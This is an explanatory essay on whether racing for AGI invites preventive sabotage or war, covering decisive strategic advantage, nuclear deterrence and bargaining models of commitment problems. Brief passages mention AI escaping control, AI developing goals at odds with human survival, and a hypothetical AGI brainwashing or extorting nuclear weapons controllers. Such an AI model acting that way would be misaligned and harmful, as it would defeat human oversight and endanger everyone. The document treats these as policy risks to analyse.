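# Preventive war over AGI: whether a race for advanced AI invites attack, and how that risk compares with a rival getting there first

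## The claim that a race for AGI invites attack

According to the preventive-war argument, a country racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, may provoke its rivals into attacking the project before it succeeds. Some strategists expect that the first country to have AGI could gain a lasting, overwhelming advantage over all others. A rival that shares this expectation and fears permanent subordination has a reason to use sabotage or force while it still can. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind, though the reasoning applies to any two powers that distrust each other.

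Suppose that AI systems do most of the research at state A's leading laboratory, and that state B's spies think A is perhaps six months from AGI. B's laboratories are two years behind. Both states have nuclear weapons. A's government publicly promises to threaten nobody. B's leaders can trust the promise, spend heavily on a race they will probably lose, offer A a deal, break into A's networks and corrupt the training run (the months of computation that produce an AI model), or fire missiles at the data centres where it takes place. Sabotage and missile strikes lose most of their value once A's system works, so B cannot put the decision off for long. B faces this choice even if A is not hostile, because B is responding to what A will be able to do.

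### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use the term for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They consider it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, and acknowledge that some researchers reject the term. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, contributors mostly add that the system must work with some autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised a discussion in which experts wanted to drop benchmark scores from the definition and ask instead whether a system can automate much of research and development, run by itself for long periods, or change military outcomes. This last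 definition is the most useful for the preventive-war argument, since a rival would respond to what a system could do, whatever its makers called it.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". AGI could lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Anyone who expects such a loop will find a lead of a few months in AGI far more alarming than the same lead in fighter aircraft.

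A preemptive strike answers an attack that the striking state believes is imminent, as when enemy bombers are already on the runway. A preventive attack comes earlier, when nobody is about to attack the state but it expects the balance of power to worsen and prefers to fight now. The difference matters morally and legally because preemption is much closer to self-defence. Writing on AI often confuses the two. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a September 2026 commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, uses the phrase "preemptive strike" for an attack that would be preventive, since it would hit a project before it threatened anybody directly. The case is borderline if B believes that A would disarm it as soon as the new system was ready. B's leaders would then describe their own attack as preemptive, and they might sincerely think so.

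Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from an act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, deterrence rests on second-strike capability: forces, such as missile submarines, that can survive an attack and still retaliate. When both sides have such forces, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, which strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD). The political scientist James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to overcome the rival's deterrent, and much of the alarm about AGI comes from the fear that AGI could make this possible.

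### The four premises

Put as an argument, the claim looks like this:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, could give the state that gets it first lasting dominance over its rivals, or the rivals believe that it could.
2. The leading state cannot make a believable promise not to use that dominance.
3. A rival can see the lead coming, and can stop it or delay it.
4. To that rival, attacking looks less bad than subordination.

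Therefore racing towards AGI raises the risk of sabotage or war.

The argument relies heavily on the second half of premise 1. The dominance it describes is called a decisive strategic advantage, and whether AI could deliver one is seriously disputed. But the argument needs only that the rival's leaders believe it could. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller makes this point about nuclear forces, arguing that even if a disarming first strike with the help of AGI is a technical fantasy, fear that a rival is close to being able to launch one could motivate preventive action. To defeat the argument at this premise, a sceptic has to show that governments also doubt that AI could deliver such an advantage.

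Premise 2 is a matter of degree. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could show that it would not use its AI systems to trample other states. It suggests that raising those states' confidence, even without fully convincing them, might be enough to keep them from going to war.

The sources disagree most openly over premise 3. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a state could not eliminate a rival's programme. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), raises a separate doubt, that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable. In that case, B would never get the clear warning it had in the scenario above.

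*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* presents both sides of premise 4 well. Policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something seemingly harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the temptation to attack would grow if the other side's AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

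A rough inequality shows how the premises combine. Let *d* be the chance, as B sees it, that AGI gives A the means to dominate; *u* the chance that A would then use them; *s* the chance that an attack stops the project; *L* the loss to B from subordination; and *C* the cost to B of attacking, retaliation included. If B waits, it expects to lose *d* × *u* × *L*. If B attacks, it pays *C* and still faces the old threat whenever the attack fails, which comes to *C* + (1 − *s*) × *d* × *u* × *L*. Attacking is the better choice when

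*s* × *d* × *u* × *L* > *C*.

If each of the three chances is one in two, B should attack only if it thinks subordination more than eight times as bad as the consequences of attacking. If each is one in five, the ratio rises to 125. Moderate doubts about several premises therefore combine into a strong case for waiting. The result also depends heavily on the kind of attack. For a missile strike that would probably start a nuclear war, *C* is about as large as *L*, so no values of the chances justify it. For a deniable cyberattack, *C* is small, and the inequality can hold even if B is fairly sceptical. The inequality ignores attacks that only buy time, and it assumes that leaders calculate coolly, which is doubtful in a crisis. If the argument is right, sabotage is much more likely than open war, and war would come mostly through sabotage that escalates.

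Another argument for the conclusion doesn't need the first two premises. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a state which hurries and loses control of its AI endangers everyone. So B might fully trust A's intentions and still want to stop A because it doubts A's competence.

Sarah Kreps, in Kreps and colleagues, accepts much of this account of mutual suspicion but rejects the conclusion. She thinks the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states must guess at each other's capabilities, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues in effect that speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on transparency, but rivals who fear sabotage have strong reasons to hide their projects.

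### The risk on the other side

If racing invites attack, the obvious advice is to slow down. The standard reply is that a country which slows down may hand AGI to its rival. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, has said that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) answers that statement with a formal model of two superpowers, in which a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the expected cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. This debate tends to conflate one country stopping alone with both stopping under an agreement that each can check, and the AEI objection is much weaker against a joint stop.

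The case for racing and the case for fearing attack share a premise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists four assumptions behind the view that the United States should race, including that control of AGI confers a decisive strategic advantage and that some other actor is racing or soon will be. The assumption about decisive advantage is roughly premise 1 above. Anyone who thinks AGI would bring no lasting dominance should worry less about a Chinese lead and, other things equal, less about a Chinese attack. An American hawk who says the winner takes everything gives Beijing a reason to act before the race ends. The two risks rise together, so a policy based on only one of them will get the other wrong.

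### Where the idea came from

The reasoning predates AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early Cold War the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, despite his pacifism, suggested that the West use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union before it could grow stronger. In both his case and the AGI case, the side considering an attack fears that the balance of power will soon worsen for it. But Russell wanted the leading state to stop one that was catching up, whereas B in the scenario is behind and wants to stop the leader from getting away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), among other works, for the claim that states have resorted to preventive war when a rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

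For some years the discussion in Washington was mostly about winning the AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this discussion from the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls on advanced chips. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, which claimed that the military advantage from advanced AI "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The same year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation (The Washington Times, 2025).

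Early in 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a newspaper advertisement headlined "America Must Win the AI War". Within weeks he was a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The paper warns that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and proposes a deterrence regime based on that threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The idea of reducing the danger by reassuring rivals came later. *Demonstrating Restraint* reports that the people who have warned of preventive conflict over AI differ enormously on how likely it is.

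### Who is racing, and for what

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. When Brookings published *China is running multiple AI races*, the American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and they have since raised their plans. According to the same analysis, China's companies are also rushing to build world-class models but are "playing a different game".

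It is harder to tell whether China's government is pursuing AGI. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, and described a broad effort that runs from chips and computing infrastructure to AI models and their applications. The official account of Xi Jinping's remarks reproduced in AEI's *China's AI Strategy* also emphasizes combining AI with industry, upgrading traditional sectors and sharing data. But work from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points the other way. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* lists a related expert assessment of the Chinese scientific literature that supports China's public claim to be working towards AGI, and a July 2022 study identified 30 Chinese institutions in the field. Both readings can be true,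 because scientists can pursue AGI for years while the country's leaders care mostly about industrial uses of AI.

In August 2026, CNAS researchers considered four ways of interpreting China and concluded that the truth is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists likewise cautioned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

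Later evidence suggests that Chinese views on advanced AI are shifting. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, though some may take it as the journal's own view and it doesn't call for slowing down. Chinese laboratories now talk openly about AI that improves itself, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Also in November, a day after meeting Xi, Donald Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short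 record of the meeting does little to clarify the phrase.

If Beijing does not much believe in AGI, the United States has less need to race and China has less reason to attack an American project. Both effects weaken as belief in AGI spreads. *Qiushi*'s warning is mainly relevant to the fear of losing control, which can make a foreign project look dangerous even to a government that does not expect it to bring American dominance.

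The United States could also be the attacker. A CNAS report advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, discusses options from infiltration and cyberattack to bombing data centres, which he calls the most dangerous. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* pointed out that a Chinese official could use the same reasoning to justify an attack on American data centres.

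## Whether a lead in AI could give lasting dominance

### What would count as decisive

Most military leads fade. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but it could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe. A decisive strategic advantage would be much stronger. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Demonstrating Restraint*, following a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, defines it as a state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to stay in that position indefinitely. A state whose rivals catch up after five years would not qualify, however much it got out of them in the meantime.

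Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* proposes a narrower test, which a state passes if it can knock out the nuclear arsenals of all other states at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. If the United States could disarm only China, it would fail, because it would still face Russia's arsenal. This test is easier to apply than Coates's, but it covers only a single moment. A state that passes might fail a few months later, once its rivals have dispersed their missiles, so it would have to strike before then or lose the chance. To gain a lasting advantage, it would also have to stop every other state from rebuilding.

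Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state with a "strategic monopoly" could "reshape world affairs on its own terms", which is close to Coates's definition. They use "subnuclear dominance" for a lesser advantage, superiority in conflicts that stay below the nuclear threshold. James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, explains why the gap between the two is so wide. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which strength and skill decide, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the stakes, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal. AGI might still help a state take territory that matters less to its rival, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China in the opening stages of an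 attack on Taiwan.

Between nuclear powers, lasting dominance depends on neutralizing the weaker side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) also treat this second-strike ability as the main obstacle for a first AGI state that wants to win a war outright.

### How a small lead might grow

A lead in AI could give dominance because, once AI systems do most AI research, the state with the best systems should improve them fastest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since a few months could separate systems at roughly human level from substantially superhuman ones.

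Automating research doesn't widen a lead by itself, though. Suppose that A doubles the capability of its AI every six months and that B does the same, a year behind. A then stays four times as capable as B for as long as both keep the pace. The lead compounds only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If every doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, and B follows the same path a year later, A is about five times as capable as B after one year and about thirty times as capable after two. A's advantage could also shrink, even with B still a year behind, if each doubling took longer than the last, perhaps because researchers had used up the easy ideas or because experiments needed more chips than anyone had. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody measures capability in such tidy units. The two camps disagree about whether automated research speeds itself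 up faster than the problems get harder.

The leader must then turn better AI into better weapons. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He imagines AGI might allow a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on computer networks so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind. The victim would presumably still have missile submarines at sea. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and list cyberwarfare that might completely disable a rival's retaliatory forces.

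Speed is central to the argument. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an internet forum, considers a scenario in which the United States had a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. Washington would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces, and Moscow would have been tempted to strike first. In reality, new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to protect its deterrent. The essay warns that automated military research could put the leader years or decades ahead before a rival could respond.

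Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold and make a disarming strike realistic. Cost matters because a deterrent's safety depends partly on how much hardware each side has, and a navy that can afford ten times as many underwater drones can search far more sea. A paper by OpenAI assumes, for illustration, that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that by 2040 the field has made about a century of progress at the old rate. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected by the end of that submarine's service life. The example points to a real weakness, since navies fix a submarine's design decades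 before they retire it.

### Finding every launcher

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined the problem in the Foreign Affairs article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, they said a state could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying all its weapons before launch, disabling the networks its leaders use to order a launch, or building missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

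Destroying every weapon requires finding every submarine. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the sea distorts it and shipping drowns it out. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining sonar with magnetic sensors, satellite images of wakes and intercepted signals, and by coordinating fleets of underwater drones. The submarines' owner could respond with jamming, or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. However, at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland,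 Iceland and the United Kingdom.

On land, Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move around and hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Suppose B has 100 such launchers and A can locate each with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. The chance that A locates all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of locating all 100, A would need a probability of 99.99 percent for each. If A has a 99 percent chance of locating each launcher and a 95 percent chance of destroying each one it locates, its chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.2 percent, and B keeps about six on average.

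Assuming that A finds or misses each launcher independently makes the defender look somewhat safer than it is. Bad weather, a clever decoy or a software fault could hide many launchers at once, which makes a clean sweep more likely and failure much worse. In the extreme case, A has a 99 percent chance of finding every launcher and a 1 percent chance of finding none. Those odds might tempt a reckless leader, but no leader could know that they were the true odds. Fearon points out that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse the whole strike against a real enemy. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

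Real arsenals make a disarming first strike harder still. The Pentagon estimates that China has just over 600 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association. China has also built 350 new missile silos, and the Pentagon thinks about 100 of them hold missiles. Silos don't move, but an attacker that cannot tell the full ones from the empty ones has to hit them all. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), a summary of the interview, gives the example of a first strike that is 95 percent effective. Against 600 warheads, it would leave about 30. Winter-Levy adds that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one survived, the attacker would probably not gain a victory worth having.

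AI might even make hiding easier. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports the view of Edward Geist, who wrote a book on AI and nuclear warfare, that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" because it improves deception as well as detection. Fearon draws on Geist's work to argue that a defender can make the search as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

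### Cutting communications and stopping missiles

A leader might instead try to keep the rival's launch order from getting through. Fearon thinks such an attack would work only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government while the networks were down. A state that feared this could isolate its nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and rely on printed code tables. It could also set up forces that retaliate automatically, which Rodriguez lists among the complications for an attacker, but this would make an accidental war more likely.

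Fearon considers perfect missile defence even less plausible than a perfect first strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, cheap decoys multiply the targets, and nobody can test the whole system at scale. Even a perfect defence would stop only missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo, partly, Fearon thinks, because of concerns about American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

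Fearon considers the disarming strike and the perfect shield separately, but a country that combined them would need less from each. In the example above, six launchers survived. If each carries one warhead and A's defences stop nine warheads in ten, the chance that none gets through is about 53 percent. If the defences stop ninety-nine in a hundred, it is 94 percent. A government with a small arsenal should worry more about this combination than about either capability alone. A would still have a real chance of losing a city, and B could raise that chance by adding warheads and decoys.

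Most of these countermeasures take time, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast improvement in AI could open windows of vulnerability before rivals adapt. Fearon also makes a large exception for an AGI that could brainwash or extort the people who control nuclear weapons, and he doesn't know what could be done about it. He sets this possibility aside because, if a debate assumes that AGI can do anything physics allows, the only policy worth discussing is destroying all AI work everywhere. That is a sensible reason to leave it out of a policy debate, but it isn't evidence that such an AGI is impossible.

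According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Coates concludes that a state that alone had AGI would probably not gain a decisive strategic advantage, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. The evidence supports this conclusion as long as the weaker state has some years to respond. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few months, the sceptics' historical examples would be much less reliable.

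### Turning AGI into power

*Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report, argues that neither the United States nor China would gain geopolitical dominance automatically by building AGI. The state would have to apply its AGI to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable. The report proposes five ways AGI could change the balance of power: faster economic growth, greater influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects.

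Growth would make a state richer but would not necessarily let it dictate to a nuclear-armed rival. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still has limited leverage over Moscow on the issues Russia cares about most. As for information, Fearon expects AGI to help individuals and small groups run influence campaigns, which could weaken the leading state's society as well as its rival's.

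Institutions are slow to adopt new military capabilities. Fearon points out that an AGI's brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Mitre, drawing on the history of military innovation, says that adopting a new technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough. Fearon also guesses that AGI would favour the defence in conventional war, because attackers have to expose themselves while they cross ground and better targeting makes this deadlier.

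The two remaining mechanisms could easily leave the leader worse off. A state that loses control of its AGI endangers itself, and a state whose workers and voters turn against each other over AGI may be less able to use it. CNAS advises Washington to prepare programmes to cushion the effects on society at home and abroad. A rival that expected either outcome would have a reason to wait, unless the leader's loss of control endangered the rival too.

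### How long the lead would have to last

To gain lasting dominance, A has to design, build, deploy and learn to use new weapons before B acquires comparable AI or finds another way to protect its forces. If this takes three years and B is one year behind, B's own AGI will be working on countermeasures for two of those years. A longer lead or much faster factories would leave B less time. Cyberweapons are an exception because, as Pimpale observes, they need only a computer, so a short lead would favour a cyberattack more than any other route to dominance.

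B might also shorten the lead by theft. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This advice makes sense only if a state that comes second can recover. But theft helps much less if the leader's AI improves so fast that a stolen copy is obsolete within weeks.

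Analysts often measure the American lead over China as the number of months between an American model's release and the release of a Chinese model that matches its test scores. This measure covers only released models and the tasks testers chose. It leaves out how many chips each country can devote to automated research and how quickly its armed forces adopt new technology. A constant gap in months can also hide a compounding lead in capability. In the example with ever shorter doublings, A stays exactly one year ahead of B while going from five times as capable to thirty times as capable.

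### What a rival might believe

Governments will have to act on guesses about whether a lead in AI would give lasting dominance. After a series of workshops with AI and nuclear specialists, RAND (2020) concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do. RAND gave the example of being able to find and target every enemy launcher. This is extremely hard to achieve, but states want it and might pursue it even though the attempt would alarm their rivals. The Modern War Institute at West Point has noted that a rival's level of AI is harder to verify than a nuclear test.

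Doubt about whether a disarming strike would work affects the two sides differently. A's president would want near certainty before ordering one, and a 37 percent chance of destroying B's whole deterrent would fall far short. B's leaders don't know how confident A is, but they see its satellites and underwater drones and hear its speeches about winning the AI race. A 37 percent chance of losing their whole deterrent would terrify them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

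Mistaken beliefs could also keep the peace. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that adversaries may doubt that an AI-enabled advantage is possible, doubt that the United States is about to get one, or expect to catch up soon. But it also quotes a finding about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with the power of the American state, which suggests how easily a government might read too much into a rival's progress.

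## Why an expected shift in power can cause a war

B's leaders may not attack even if they believe that A is about to gain a dangerous lead. A war would hurt both states, so A has a strong reason to offer terms that B would prefer to fighting. Anyone who predicts a preventive war has to explain why the two cannot settle. The argument's second premise, that A cannot make a believable promise to hold back, is meant to explain this.

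### Why a deal should exist

James Fearon addressed this question in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thirty years before he wrote about AGI. He imagined two people dividing $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20). Both would do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69, because a deal saves the $40 that fighting would cost them together.

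For the result to apply to states, leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they must be able to divide whatever is in dispute. Fearon thinks they usually can, since states can pay each other or trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. Supremacy in AI looks hard to divide, but Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a deal is possible even over an indivisible prize. Two states could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw would have to accept the result.

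Sensible governments might still fight because each hides information from the other. In 1904 Japan could not convince Russia that its army was strong without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder. A state with a powerful AI cyberweapon would face the same problem, since demonstrating the weapon would show its rival which vulnerabilities to fix. Governments might also fight because one of them could not be trusted to keep a bargain after it became stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's article to superintelligence, claims that both problems add to the risk of war but that the lack of trust matters more.

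### The promise that A cannot keep

Suppose that A offers B generous terms today if B leaves its AI projects alone. Once A has AGI, B's threat to fight will carry less weight and no court can hold A to the old terms, so A can demand new ones. B can foresee this, so A's offer is worth less to B than it appears. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state that will be stronger later cannot make a believable promise today not to exploit its strength.

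B is the "declining" state even if its own AI improves every month, because its power is falling relative to A's. According to Fearon, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, so B need not expect A to invade. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to bargain very hard. An AGI-armed A might likewise dictate terms on trade, technology or Taiwan without using force.

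In Fearon's account, an expected shift in power can cause war even if the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and neither is especially greedy. In 1914 Austria-Hungary and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger the Austrian empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was stronger it would have drifted into a somewhat more aggressive policy, because Austria would have had to put up with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that leaders' aims may change as dominance comes within reach, or that leaders may lose office to people with other aims.

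Fearon doesn't blame the First World War on this logic alone. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he thinks the fear of Russian growth mainly made them more willing to risk war. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who has argued that preventive motives rarely cause a war by themselves.

Under this theory, an attack is preventive only if the attacker is trying to avoid a loss of relative power, so an attack made only out of fear that A's AI would escape control does not count. Powell finds the same logic in preemptive war, because a state that passes up the chance to strike first gives that advantage to its opponent, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

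A commitment problem has remedies in principle. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and A could do something similar by sharing its AI. B could also solve the problem if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, because A's growth would then gain A nothing in bargaining. Nuclear weapons partly provide this commitment, because they make it somewhat believable that a weaker state would risk catastrophe when its survival is at stake.

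### A worked example

Suppose states A and B are bargaining over a prize, perhaps influence over a region and its trade, that yields a benefit of 1 in each period. Both value a benefit next period at 0.9 times the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If they fight, the winner takes the entire stream from then on. War costs B an amount *c*. B has a 0.5 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.1 from the next period on, when A has AGI. A makes the offers, and B accepts or fights. Both know all these numbers, and neither seeks nor avoids risk.

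If B fights now, it can expect 5 − *c*. If B waits, the most A can give it at once is the whole of the current benefit, 1. In the next period a war would be worth only 1 − *c* to B, so A need offer no more than that, and if *c* is above 1 it need offer nothing. B therefore fights if

5 − *c* > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 − *c*),

where max means the larger of the two numbers. The condition holds for every *c* below 4, which means any war that costs B less than 40 percent of everything at stake. A would gladly pay more to avoid the war. But it has only today's benefit to hand over, and B knows that A will have no reason to hand over tomorrow's.

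If B's chance of winning falls only to 0.45, waiting is worth 5.05 − 0.9*c* to B, which is always more than the 5 − *c* it expects from fighting now, so no value of *c* produces a war. A large shift also does not cause war if it is slow enough. If B's chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over ten periods, four percentage points at a time, A can avoid war in every period by giving B enough of the benefit. With *c* at 1, A has to give B about three quarters of the first period's benefit and a little less each time after that.

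Powell worked out a general condition. Let *V* be the value of the whole stream, δ the discount factor (0.9 here), and *M*ₐ and *M*ᵦ what A and B could each expect from fighting. War is unavoidable if

δ × *M*ₐ(next period) − *M*ₐ(now) > *V* − [*M*ₐ(now) + *M*ᵦ(now)].

The left side measures how much A's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two states together would save by not fighting. Powell's condition holds no matter which state makes the offers, so it is stricter than the one in the example. If war costs each state *c*, Powell's condition is met only when *c* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 4, the outcome depends on how hard B expects A to bargain after the shift. If B expects A to take everything its strength allows, B fights now. If B expects A to leave it a decent share, B may wait. So A's restraint can matter even though the theory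 assumes that A cannot commit to it in advance.

B will seldom be certain that the shift is coming. Let *q* be the probability that B gives it, and suppose that B's chance of winning otherwise stays at 0.5. Waiting now has a better side, because the danger may never appear. Repeating the calculation gives the belief at which B would attack:

| Cost of war to B (prize worth 10) | B attacks if *q* is above |
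|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 3.5 | 63% |
| 4 or more | never |

If B expects heavy losses from war, it attacks only when it is close to certain that A will pull ahead, but if it expects light losses, it attacks even when it puts the chance at one in six. The danger is greatest when B expects light losses and A's coming dominance looks nearly certain, because B would then attack even if its estimates of the losses or the odds were far off.

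Sabotage is the most obvious way for B to attack without heavy losses, but unlike war in the example, it can only stop the shift and cannot win B the prize. Suppose that B would suffer losses of 3 from war and puts the chance of the shift at 20 percent, well below the 44 percent that would justify war. B's position next period is worth 2 if nothing has changed and 0 if A has pulled ahead. A sabotage campaign with an even chance of stopping the shift for good is then worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.18. B gains from sabotage if its expected losses from the campaign, including from retaliation, are below that. If B is certain of the shift, the same campaign is worth 0.9. A also cannot easily prevent sabotage by offering a concession, because B can accept it and secretly corrupt the training run anyway.

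### Projects that a rival cannot see

In the example, A's strength grows on its own, as a population does. An AGI project is something people choose to build, which changes the analysis. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes shifts of that size caused by economic growth as "exceedingly rare".

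If state B can see its rival A making an investment that would overturn the balance of power, B will attack before the balance shifts. A can anticipate this, so it doesn't invest. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that peace always prevails under perfect transparency. If A can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before B finds out. B can anticipate that too, and it may attack on suspicion, without conclusive evidence that a project exists.

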